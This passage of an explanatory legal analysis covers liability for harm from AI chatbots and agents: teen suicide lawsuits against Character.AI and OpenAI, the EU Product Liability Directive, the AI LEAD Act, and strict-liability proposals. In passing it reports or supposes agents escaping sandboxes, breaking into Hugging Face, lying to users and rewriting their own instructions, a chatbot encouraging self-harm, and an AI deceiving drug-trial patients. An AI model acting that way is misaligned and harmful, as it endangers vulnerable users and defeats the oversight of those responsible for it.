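Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a chatbot every night for two months and says more and more often that life isn't worth living. At first the chatbot gives the number of a crisis line. Weeks later, late in a very long conversation, it agrees that nobody would miss the teenager and advises against telling the family. The teenager attempts suicide and survives with serious injuries, and the parents sue the developer.

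The table applies the three kinds of defect that most US courts recognise. They come from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of product liability law by the American Law Institute.

| Kind of defect | Ordinary example | The parents' argument | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturing: one unit departs from the intended design | One bottle in a million has a crack | The developer's own rules forbid the chatbot to encourage self-harm | Every copy of the model has the same tendency |
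| Design: every unit is unreasonably dangerous | A car's fuel tank bursts in minor crashes | The developer could have built the chatbot to stop or redirect such conversations | The parents may have to describe a safer design |
| Warning: the maker didn't mention a foreseeable risk | A medicine's label omits a serious side effect | The developer knew that its safeguards weaken in long conversations and didn't tell parents | A warning might have changed nothing |

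A manufacturing defect claim would help the parents most if a court accepted it, because a manufacturer is liable for a cracked bottle however good its quality control was. But a court would probably treat a flaw in every copy as a design defect.

The warning argument is more realistic. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its models' safety training can become less reliable in long conversations. An on-screen notice would probably not have helped a suicidal teenager, but a message to the parents might have. Even a good warning doesn't excuse a design that the developer could easily have made safer, so most of the dispute would be about design.

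### Two tests for a design defect

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. This test helps the parents, since hardly anyone expects a chatbot to encourage a child to commit suicide. But as news reports of such cases accumulate, a developer can argue that people now know the risk. California courts also limit the test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors know what nobody should say to a suicidal child, but they may have no idea how often even a competent AI agent can be expected to misread a stock system.

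The risk-utility test compares a design's dangers with its benefits. In many states the claimant must also identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have made the product safer. The parents might propose a monitor that looks for signs of suicide risk and passes those conversations to a more cautious model. With invented figures, the yearly comparison might look like this:

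| Effect of adding the monitor | Value per year |
| --- | --- |
| Running costs | −$4 million |
| 200,000 harmless conversations interrupted, at $5 each | −$1 million |
| Five serious injuries avoided, at $10 million each | +$50 million |
| Net benefit | +$45 million |

On these figures, the chatbot without the monitor is defective. If the monitor prevented only one injury every four years, its benefit would be $2.5 million a year, half its cost, and the parents would lose.

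This is close to the Hand formula for negligence, and lawyers have long argued about whether the two differ. One difference is that the parents don't have to show who at the company made a mistake. Another, which varies by state, is who has to prove whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the maker has to prove that they do once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury. That matters a lot for AI, because the developer has most of the evidence.

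The alternative design requirement could be hard to meet if the claimant had to explain how to retrain the model. Perhaps nobody knows how to make a model that never encourages self-harm and is just as useful otherwise. The claimant can more easily propose safeguards outside the model, such as monitors, age checks, time limits and alerts to parents. If a rival already uses them, the developer can't easily call them impractical. The developer's own later improvements may also help the claimant. Many courts don't let a claimant use these to prove a defect, for fear of discouraging repairs, but California's state courts do in strict product liability cases.

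### Product, service or information

Companies that sell products face product liability, while those that provide services are usually liable only for carelessness. If a careful surgeon's operation goes badly, the patient has no claim against the surgeon, but if a defective scalpel caused the injury, its maker would still have to pay. A chatbot has features of both a product and a service. It runs on the developer's servers, and customers often pay by subscription, as they would for a service. But millions of people get the same chatbot, as they would a mass-produced product, and no professional considers their individual needs.

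Product liability is also harder to apply to a chatbot because it produces information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not liable. The court distinguished aviation charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product. A court could compare a chatbot that identifies mushrooms from a photo to either the book or the charts.

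### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Garcia alleged that her son had become dependent on one of the chatbots, that it had sexual conversations with him, and that it urged him to "come home" just before he died. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

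Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so she did not decide whether they were. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims about the app's design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also kept Google in the case, partly as the alleged maker of a component.

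The distinction between design and ideas will be hard to apply. In the hypothetical case, the missing monitor is clearly part of the design, but the harm to the teenager came from a series of sentences. Claimants will classify as much as they can as design, and developers will call the same things expression.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output as speech that users have a right to receive. US courts had rejected earlier claims against musicians and game makers on First Amendment grounds, including one over a song that allegedly led a young man to kill himself. Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She did not rule out accepting the argument later.

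Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Other judges can find the ruling persuasive but don't have to follow it.

### Section 230

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It does not protect a company that helped create the harmful content, so it is a poor fit for chatbots, because the developer's model writes the answers. A developer can argue that the model only recombines its training data in response to the user's words. This argument seems weak to me if the answer is new advice to a particular child, but stronger if the chatbot repeats a passage from a website.

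Claimants can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents blamed a fatal car crash on a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed because it concerned Snapchat's own design and not anyone's post. Character Technologies didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the Garcia case, so her ruling doesn't help settle how the section applies to AI.

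### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation.

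If that last allegation is true, it is strong evidence for an alternative design. OpenAI already had a monitor, so the parents would only have to show that the company could have connected it to something that intervened. The case is in a California state court, so OpenAI may have to prove that its design's benefits outweighed the risks. The parents may also be able to use as evidence the parental controls that OpenAI introduced a month after they sued.

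OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT caused the death, and raised Section 230 as a defense. It said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms by getting around its safeguards, and that those terms also barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. These are allegations too. Breaking the terms may reduce what the parents can recover, but it isn't enough by itself to defeat their claim if OpenAI could have foreseen that teenagers would break them.

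Causation may be the hardest issue. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the death, though many now make exceptions. OpenAI has also pointed to signs that Adam had considered suicide before he used ChatGPT. The parents will have to persuade a jury that a safer chatbot would probably have prevented his death.

### The states' lawsuits

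In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and eight more sued on 14 October, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The eight are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

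The eight states are suing under their consumer protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions, and has coached people to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety testing. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), some of the allegations concern AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. California's November suit over the Hugging Face attack is based on different claims.

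Consumer protection law lets the states avoid some of the problems the Raines face. If a state can prove that OpenAI misled people about safety, it may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death or that software is a product. But an injured family would usually need its own lawsuit to get compensation.

OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants policies that apply to the whole industry. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may concern earlier events. The states answer that the current version may be no safer. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that reviews technology for families, found in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

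| Case | What courts have decided | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Garcia | The product claims could proceed; no ruling on whether the allegations were true | Settled in January 2026 |
| Raine | Apparently nothing yet on whether ChatGPT was defective or caused the death | Apparently no verdict |
| The eight states | Apparently nothing yet on the main allegations | Filed less than two months earlier |

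Settlements may delay a precedent on AI product liability for some time. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media, which ended a trial before a verdict. OpenAI has the same reason to settle a strong case against it before the case sets a precedent.

### The EU's revised directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats AI systems and other software as products, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud. It replaces a directive from 1985, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a business. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify for this exemption, because the business purpose probably matters more than the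 price.

Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, and the claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design. Courts also consider foreseeable use, cybersecurity and the product's ability to keep learning, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), so a developer can't use a model's unpredictability as an excuse. But a product isn't defective just because a better version exists.

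The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned.
- Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
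- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a plausible case may be enough for the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

If the 15-year-old lived in Germany, the parents could ask for the chatbot's test results and the record of the conversations. They could also argue that encouraging suicide is an obvious malfunction. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a court can require a company to organise its evidence so that people can understand it, which would help if the technical records ran to thousands of pages. The law firm also warns companies that many EU countries don't protect in-house lawyers' advice from disclosure.

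#### Who can be sued and for what

The claimant can sue the product's manufacturer, the maker of a defective component, or anyone who substantially modifies the product and puts it back on the market. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative can be liable. If there is neither, the company that handles delivery can be liable. A distributor is liable if it doesn't identify one of these companies within a month. Online platforms can be liable in similar circumstances.

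A business that sells an AI agent under its own brand can be liable even if it rents the model, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. The model's developer could be liable too, as the maker of a component. A business that only uses AI internally is probably not a manufacturer.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that is not for business use. It removes the old directive's €500 threshold for property damage. It also covers lost or corrupted data if the owner didn't use it professionally, so a person could claim for family photos that an AI agent deleted, but a freelance photographer could not claim for a client's photos. Compensation for other purely financial losses, like the plumber's extra interest, depends on national law, since the EU withdrew its AI Liability Directive. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan,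 which leaves customers to bear the losses from an AI agent.

A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, a defence that could matter for new AI models. Member states may disallow this defence, and Finland will continue to do so. A developer can't escape liability by arguing that a defect arose only after the sale if the defect came from its own update or from its failure to provide a safety update.

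#### How many countries are ready

At least four of the 27 member states had passed their laws by early December 2026. Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so less than four months before the deadline. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no progress that the firm knew of. Germany then passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. The total could be higher, since Slovakia and the Netherlands also expected to finish in the autumn.

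Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that Sweden's proposed law would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks late.

The delay matters because an individual generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. An Austrian family might have to rely on the old law, which judges would try to interpret in line with the new directive, or seek compensation from the state for missing the deadline. The new rules also apply only to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. A chatbot released in November 2026 would normally fall under the old rules, though a major later update might count as a new product.

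### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a federal product liability law for AI, the *AI LEAD Act*, in September 2025. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it. Durbin is retiring, so reintroducing it would require at least one new sponsor.

Section 101 makes a developer liable in four situations:

1. It failed to take reasonable care over the design.
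2. It failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings.
3. It made an express promise about the system that turned out to be false.
4. It sold or distributed the system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, even if it took all possible care.

For the first type of claim, the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". The fourth doesn't require this proof, but the bill doesn't say how else a court should identify a defect. Developers would probably ask courts to require proof of an alternative design for the fourth too, which would remove much of the advantage of strict liability.

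The bill defines "design" to include a system's unexpected skills and behaviours. So a developer whose system guessed passwords could not argue that this was outside the design because nobody had planned it. A system that breaks a safety regulation is defective, while compliance counts in the developer's favour but doesn't decide the case. If the user is under 18, courts must presume that the danger was not obvious. The bill also covers financial and reputational harm and severe emotional distress, which ordinary tort law often excludes.

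Section 102 makes a deployer liable as if it were the developer when it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it and thereby causes the harm. "Deployer" includes people who use AI for personal purposes, so an ordinary user could be liable too. The retailer in the coat case did neither. Under section 302, a court would have to dismiss the retailer from the case on request if the AI company was before the court and able to pay. If the AI company was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the retailer could have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money. The bill is unclear about how the two would share a loss.

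Section 201 cancels contract terms that waive rights under the bill or unreasonably limit liability. The rule covers a developer's contract with a retailer and the terms that users accept. OpenAI could not rely on such a clause in ChatGPT's terms against a family like the Raines.

Section 301 lets the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals sue. It doesn't mention companies, although section 101's title refers to liability for harm to businesses. The warehouse firm might therefore have no right to sue under the bill, even if the bill covers the harm it suffered. This looks like a drafting mistake, and changing "individual" to "person" would fix it.

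A claimant has four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause, or longer if the claimant is a child (section 303). States may adopt stronger protections (section 304). Foreign developers may not deploy their systems in the United States unless they appoint an agent there who can receive legal papers (sections 401 to 403). This requirement partly answers the worry that strict rules favour foreign competitors, although it would be hard to enforce against someone who publishes an open-weight model online.

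Section 501 applies the bill to every lawsuit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. Families with recent losses could benefit. Developers would object that they can't go back and redesign a model they released in 2024, and would probably challenge the section in court. Congress can impose civil liability retroactively if it says so clearly, as this bill does, but courts may look closely at whether the result is fair.

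### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

*Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) takes a different approach. It is a model bill that any US state could adopt, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

| | AI LEAD Act | Model bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | Almost any software that makes or supports decisions | Broadly capable models that could cause serious harm without human control |
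| How to identify a defect | Often by an alternative design | State law, plus the quality of controls, safety measures and testing |
| Deployers | Usually dismissed if the developer can pay | Liable if they helped to cause the harm |
| Contracts | No waivers of rights or unreasonable limits on liability | No waivers, and no making others cover the developer's liability |
| Records | No special duty | Developer keeps them for six years; a court may assume the worst if they are missing |
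| Past events | Covers past harm if the lawsuit is new | Covers only later harm, but from models of any age |

The model bill's time rule is easier to defend because a developer would know about the law before the harm occurred and could still update or withdraw the model, at least if it hadn't released the parameters.

The model bill also goes further than California's AB 316, which still lets a defendant argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Under the bill, it is no defence that the AI model acted unexpectedly or against its design. OpenAI might otherwise raise that defence if a victim of its agents' second escape brought a product claim. But a court would still apply the state's existing tests for a defect, some of which consider only foreseeable risks, so a defendant might still be able to argue that the product was not defective because the risk was unforeseeable.

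A court would also ask whether people could realistically have used the model's controls to prevent the harm. An approval button would not by itself protect the developer if the people using it had no time to check each step. This test responds to Elish's warning about scapegoats.

### Does the harm depend on how people use it?

Developers often object that a general-purpose model is neither safe nor dangerous in itself. The same model can help a nurse check a dose and a thief write a convincing email. The developer doesn't choose the retailer's instructions or the customer's request, so developers argue that making them pay for the outcome would be like making a steel company pay for a stabbing. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case is partly this kind of argument, because the company blames the way Adam used ChatGPT.

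General Motors argued similarly in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968) that it had no duty to make cars safer in a crash, because crashing is not a car's intended use. A federal appeals court held that crashes are a foreseeable result of driving, so a manufacturer must take reasonable steps to limit the injuries. It is at least as foreseeable that a teenager will confide in a chatbot. The AI LEAD Act applies the same principle by covering systems that are dangerous when people misuse them in a reasonably foreseeable way.

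Tsalidis adds that only the developer has access to the training data, test results and design choices that determine whether a model is reasonably safe, and that developers use contracts to pass liability to businesses that can't check any of this. This is a good reason to keep developers liable, but a weaker reason to excuse deployers. In the coat case, the retailer, not the AI company, could have required a person's approval before the retailer's agent logged in to an unfamiliar system. The AI LEAD Act would dismiss most deployers and leave their carelessness to state negligence law. The model bill lets a victim sue the developer and the deployer in one product claim.

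The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because someone can download one, remove its safeguards and use it for something the developer never wanted. Both bills have an exception for substantial changes, but the model bill's exception is narrow. The developer has to prove that the change caused the harm, and the change can't be one that the developer should have known the release would make possible. People routinely remove safeguards from open-weight models, so a developer could hardly ever meet the second condition. A state that adopted the model bill unchanged might discourage companies from releasing powerful open-weight models, which is what Meta said it feared from SB 1047.

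## Strict liability: paying for harm even without fault

A victim who sues over a defective product still has to prove the defect. For a few dangerous activities, the victim does not have to prove a defect or carelessness, and whoever carries out the activity pays for the harm it causes. No US court seems to have applied this rule to AI yet. The Future of Life Institute, Gabriel Weil and the Duke law professor Keith Porcaro have each proposed a way to do so.

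### Blasting, tigers and reservoirs

Blasting is the standard example of strict liability. A contractor who sets off dynamite has to pay if flying rock hits a neighbour's house, however carefully the crew worked. American courts adopted this rule state by state. Maine's highest court adopted it in a case where the Dyer family blamed a blasting company for damage to their property (ruling reprinted by Open Casebook). The Dyers still had to prove that the blasting caused the damage.

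People who keep wild animals are also strictly liable for the injuries those animals cause. The third *Restatement of Torts*, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's course notes *Strict Liability*, defines a wild animal as one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. A dog's owner is strictly liable only if the owner has reason to know that the dog is unusually dangerous. By analogy, a developer whose tests showed its model guessing passwords would be like an owner who knows that a dog is unusually dangerous.

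Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, also compares AI agents to animals, in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*. An airline's chatbot that offers the wrong discount is a Pomeranian, because it does little harm and has a clear owner. An agent that empties people's crypto wallets and that nobody controls is a wolf, whose victims have no one to sue. But the law on wild animals applies to wolves that somebody keeps. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's systems, so they were more like escaped zoo animals, which have a keeper.

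The English version of strict liability comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), as UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) explains. John Rylands built a reservoir to supply his cotton mill. The water broke through badly filled mineshafts and flooded Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands hadn't known the shafts led there, but the House of Lords made him pay. The rule was that people who keep something on their land that is "likely to do mischief if it escapes" do so at their own risk.

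This clearly resembles an AI agent escaping from a sandbox through an unknown flaw. However, English judges have since narrowed the rule to isolated escapes from land, and the claimant must show that the type of harm was foreseeable. According to UK Human Rights Blog, judges are unlikely to extend the rule to AI, because negligence and trespass to goods could cover most of the reported incidents.

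### Does frontier AI meet the legal test?

Under the third *Restatement*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not "one of common usage". Some states, including Maine, instead use the second *Restatement* (1977), which lists six factors for a judge to weigh. Sykes (2007) quotes most of the list in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. The table applies the factors to a frontier model.

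| Factor | Training and testing the model | Running it for customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High degree of risk | Disputed: agents have escaped, but most test runs harm nobody | Low for each conversation, though there are a great many |
| Harm likely to be great | Possibly enormous, but small in the incidents so far | The same, with the added risk of misuse |
| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Partly true, though better monitoring might have stopped the Hugging Face attack | Mostly true, since safeguards sometimes fail |
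| Not in common usage | True: few companies train such models | Probably false |
| Unsuitable place | Hardly relevant to harm over the internet | Hardly relevant |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Disputed | Probably false for most uses |

The case for strict liability is much stronger for training and testing than for running a chatbot. A court might well treat a hacking test with the safeguards off as abnormally dangerous, though the two sides would still argue over how risky it was. The course notes describe a farmer whose controlled fires spread to neighbouring land about 10% of the time despite every reasonable precaution. Only about one in 23,500 of the test runs Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in, but a judge could assess the risk of the whole testing programme instead of a single run.

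*Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (2009) notes that the third *Restatement* helps claimants by no longer making an activity's value a direct factor. However, common usage now rules out strict liability altogether, which makes claims harder. In 1978 Alaska's Supreme Court quoted the reasoning that explosives are not in common usage because "a comparatively small number of persons" handle them (Justia). Comparatively few developers train frontier models, too. But Steven Shavell, a Harvard law professor, points out in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) that an activity can count as common even if only one company does it, as long as it is pervasive, as gas pipelines are. A model that half the offices in a city use seems pervasive in much the same way.

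Misuse is another obstacle. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, not everyone took reasonable care, so the first condition fails. Ramakrishnan says courts have refused to hold gun sellers strictly liable for similar reasons. The test therefore suits an agent that misbehaves on its own better than one that follows a criminal's instructions. The harm must also be physical, which includes property damage but probably not stolen data or lost orders. The warehouse firm would again have to argue about whether a corrupted database counts as physical harm.

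Renee Henson, in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that the doctrine fits AI because its creators admit that they don't know what it can do. Weil makes a similar case in *Your AI Breaks It?*, comparing AI developers with people who blast rock or keep tigers. A judge could accept these arguments, but most would probably hesitate to put software in the same category as dynamite when negligence law is available. Legislatures can avoid this problem by declaring an activity abnormally dangerous.

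### The activity-level argument

The main economic argument for strict liability is that negligence law makes people careful but doesn't make them do less of something dangerous. A careful driver who takes a longer route for the scenery puts more pedestrians at risk, but no court will call the detour negligent. Shavell argues that strict liability corrects this, because people who pay for all the harm they cause will cut back when an activity isn't worth its risks.

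The developer in the $1 billion example buys the $2 million safeguard, which leaves a 0.5% chance of disaster and an expected loss of $5 million. Suppose the project earns $3 million after all its costs, including the safeguard. Under negligence, a developer that took due care owes nothing, so it goes ahead and keeps the $3 million. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $5 million in damages, so it would lose $2 million on average and cancels the project. In general, a strictly liable developer goes ahead only if

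V > p × L

where V is its profit before any damages, p is the remaining probability of the loss, and L is the size of the loss.

Cancelling is the right decision here because the project costs its victims more than it earns. The result changes if the project also benefits people who don't pay for it, such as patients who recover because of research the model made possible. The table's figures are in millions of dollars.

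| Profit | Benefit to others | Expected loss to victims | Net benefit to society | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | −2 | Goes ahead | Cancels |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | +3 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | +2 | Goes ahead | Cancels |

Strict liability gives the right result for the first project and the wrong one for the third, while negligence does the reverse. So the better rule depends partly on how much of a model's benefit its developer can charge for.

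Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court would never think to require. Shavell's example is a construction firm that replaces an old crane with a safer one, although nobody could easily prove that the old one needed replacing. An AI developer might similarly wait six months for better tools to inspect its model. A victim suing for negligence would struggle to prove that a reasonable company would have waited.

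Weil argues that negligence law can't help when no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing the model at all can be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan is probably right about models that are plainly too dangerous to release. But the first project in the table falls short by only $2 million, and a jury would need accurate figures for the profit and the risk to see that. Strict liability leaves the calculation to the developer, who has the best information.

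### Weil's proposal

Weil would apply strict liability to harm from advanced AI systems whose behaviour their developers can't reliably predict or control. If several companies worked on a system, any company whose own step was abnormally dangerous would be strictly liable, and the others would be liable only if they were negligent.

Even strict liability gives developers too little reason to worry about the largest disasters. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a company that kills a million people will go bankrupt long before it has compensated the families. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil estimates that liability insurance is limited to around $10 billion, which would cover roughly 1,000 deaths.

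Weil proposes charging for the risk of a catastrophe when something smaller goes wrong. The charge would be punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. Suppose an AI system is running a trial of a risky new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives some patients, who take the drug and fall ill. The deception suggests that the system could have done something far worse.

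Suppose releasing this system created the two risks Weil mentions in the interview. The table values each life at $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use.

| Catastrophe | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One million deaths | 1 in 10,000 | $10 trillion | $1 billion |
| Extinction (8 billion deaths) | 1 in 1 million | $80,000 trillion | $80 billion |

The developer should therefore expect to pay $81 billion in punitive damages, spread across all the patients who can sue. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post by Weil, gives a formula for each patient's share:

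S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

- S is the patient's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes that nobody could compensate, here $81 billion.
- C_P is the patient's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total compensation that the developer should have expected to owe.
- E_P measures how far preventing this patient's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and E_A is the average for all the injuries.

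If precautions that halve the patient's risk also halve the risk of catastrophe, E_P is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. If both E_P and E_A were 1, a patient with $1 million of injuries, out of an expected total of $20 million, would get 5% of $81 billion, or $4.05 billion. If the system had merely misread a dose, and E_P were 0.2 with E_A still 1, the award would be $810 million.

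The last part of the formula is meant to stop companies from gaming it. A developer could train its model to avoid small, embarrassing incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and argues that courts should therefore give E_P a lot of weight. A developer that reduced only ordinary injuries would then not lower its total punitive damages, unless it prevented all of those injuries.

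Weil suggests that courts could estimate C_T from the harm the system actually did, but this would undercharge the developer. If there was only a one in ten chance that the system would hurt someone in a way that led to a lawsuit, the developer's expected bill from an $81 billion award would be only $8.1 billion. The award should be ten times larger to make up for the cases that don't lead to a lawsuit.

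Courts would also need a value for N. Weil proposes that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate whether the system is capable of each one and how likely it would be to do it. Experts for each side would argue about the estimates in front of a jury. Weil thinks the jury's errors would matter little if they were not biased in one direction. But if one expert puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another at one in 100 million, that part of the damages is either $80 billion or $800 million, and the jury has no good way to choose between them.

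The law is a bigger obstacle. US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they may exceed compensation. The Supreme Court has indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the patient's award is 4,050 times. Weil could reply that the Court has sometimes counted harm that a defendant might have caused but didn't. A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement, but not the constitutional limit.

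Weil (2024) admits in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that, even if courts accepted the scheme, it would deter only the kinds of catastrophe that smaller incidents tend to precede. A system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would never trigger a lawsuit in time. Weil also proposes compulsory insurance and an AI safety fund that would receive part of the punitive damages.

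Weil's main argument for relying on liability is that it doesn't require the government to know how to make AI safe. A developer that expects to pay for the risk has a reason to find out for itself, or to wait until somebody does.

### Porcaro's version

After the Hugging Face attack, Keith Porcaro suggested a simpler rule in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), under which the company that hosts a model and the model's user would be jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or using it. Judges and juries would no longer have to study the latest research to decide what a careful company would have done. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied strict liability to physical harm, not financial loss or data theft, but thinks they could extend it to these harms or state legislatures could act.

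The proposal works well for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI both hosted and used the models. It is less clear in the coat case, where the "user" could be the retailer that set up the agent or the customer who asked for a coat. If it is the customer, someone who typed one sentence could owe the warehouse firm $100,000. A statute could avoid this by covering only businesses. Porcaro's rule might also miss a developer that publishes an open-weight model but doesn't host it, since other people would be running it.

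### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) presents a strict liability bill for US states, published on 24 July alongside the Future of Life Institute's model bill on product liability. The institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity, which avoids a dispute over whether the activity is too common to qualify. The developer would be liable for catastrophic harm without proof of fault or defect, and could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

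Harm is catastrophic if it involves at least one of the following:

- 100 or more deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

The deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over 12 months across all of one developer's models. The property damage can also add up over 12 months. These thresholds resemble those in OpenAI's failed Illinois bill, but a careful developer that would have had immunity for a disaster under that bill would be strictly liable for it here.

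The bill would not help the warehouse firm if it were the only company harmed. If the same model corrupted databases at thousands of companies, their losses could add up. Counting only the $30,000 repair costs, and assuming they are property damage, the total would pass $1 billion only if more than 33,000 such companies were harmed.

A frontier developer is a company that has used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in a training run and that develops or controls a frontier model. The model must also be general-purpose and capable of causing catastrophic harm. The 10^26 threshold is in square brackets in the text, so each state can choose its own. A fixed number is easy to apply, but it will miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less computing.

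The bill exempts deployers, resellers, cloud hosts, suppliers of data and tools, universities and ordinary users, unless they belong to the same group as the developer. They can still be liable under other laws. In the coat case, the retailer would be exempt but could face a negligence claim if it had been careless. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, they are jointly and severally liable.

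Like the institute's product liability bill, this one would void indemnities that protect the developer and contract terms that waive victims' rights. It would also override arbitration clauses and give victims six years to sue after discovering the injury.

The bill makes the developer of an open-weight model strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release, including harm from modified versions. It doesn't specify whether this rule replaces or adds to its general rule, which has no time limit and covers all catastrophic harm from a frontier model. If the five-year rule replaces the general one, a developer could end its liability by publishing the model and waiting five years. If both apply, the time limit protects the developer only from claims over versions modified by others.

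### Useful products and smaller companies

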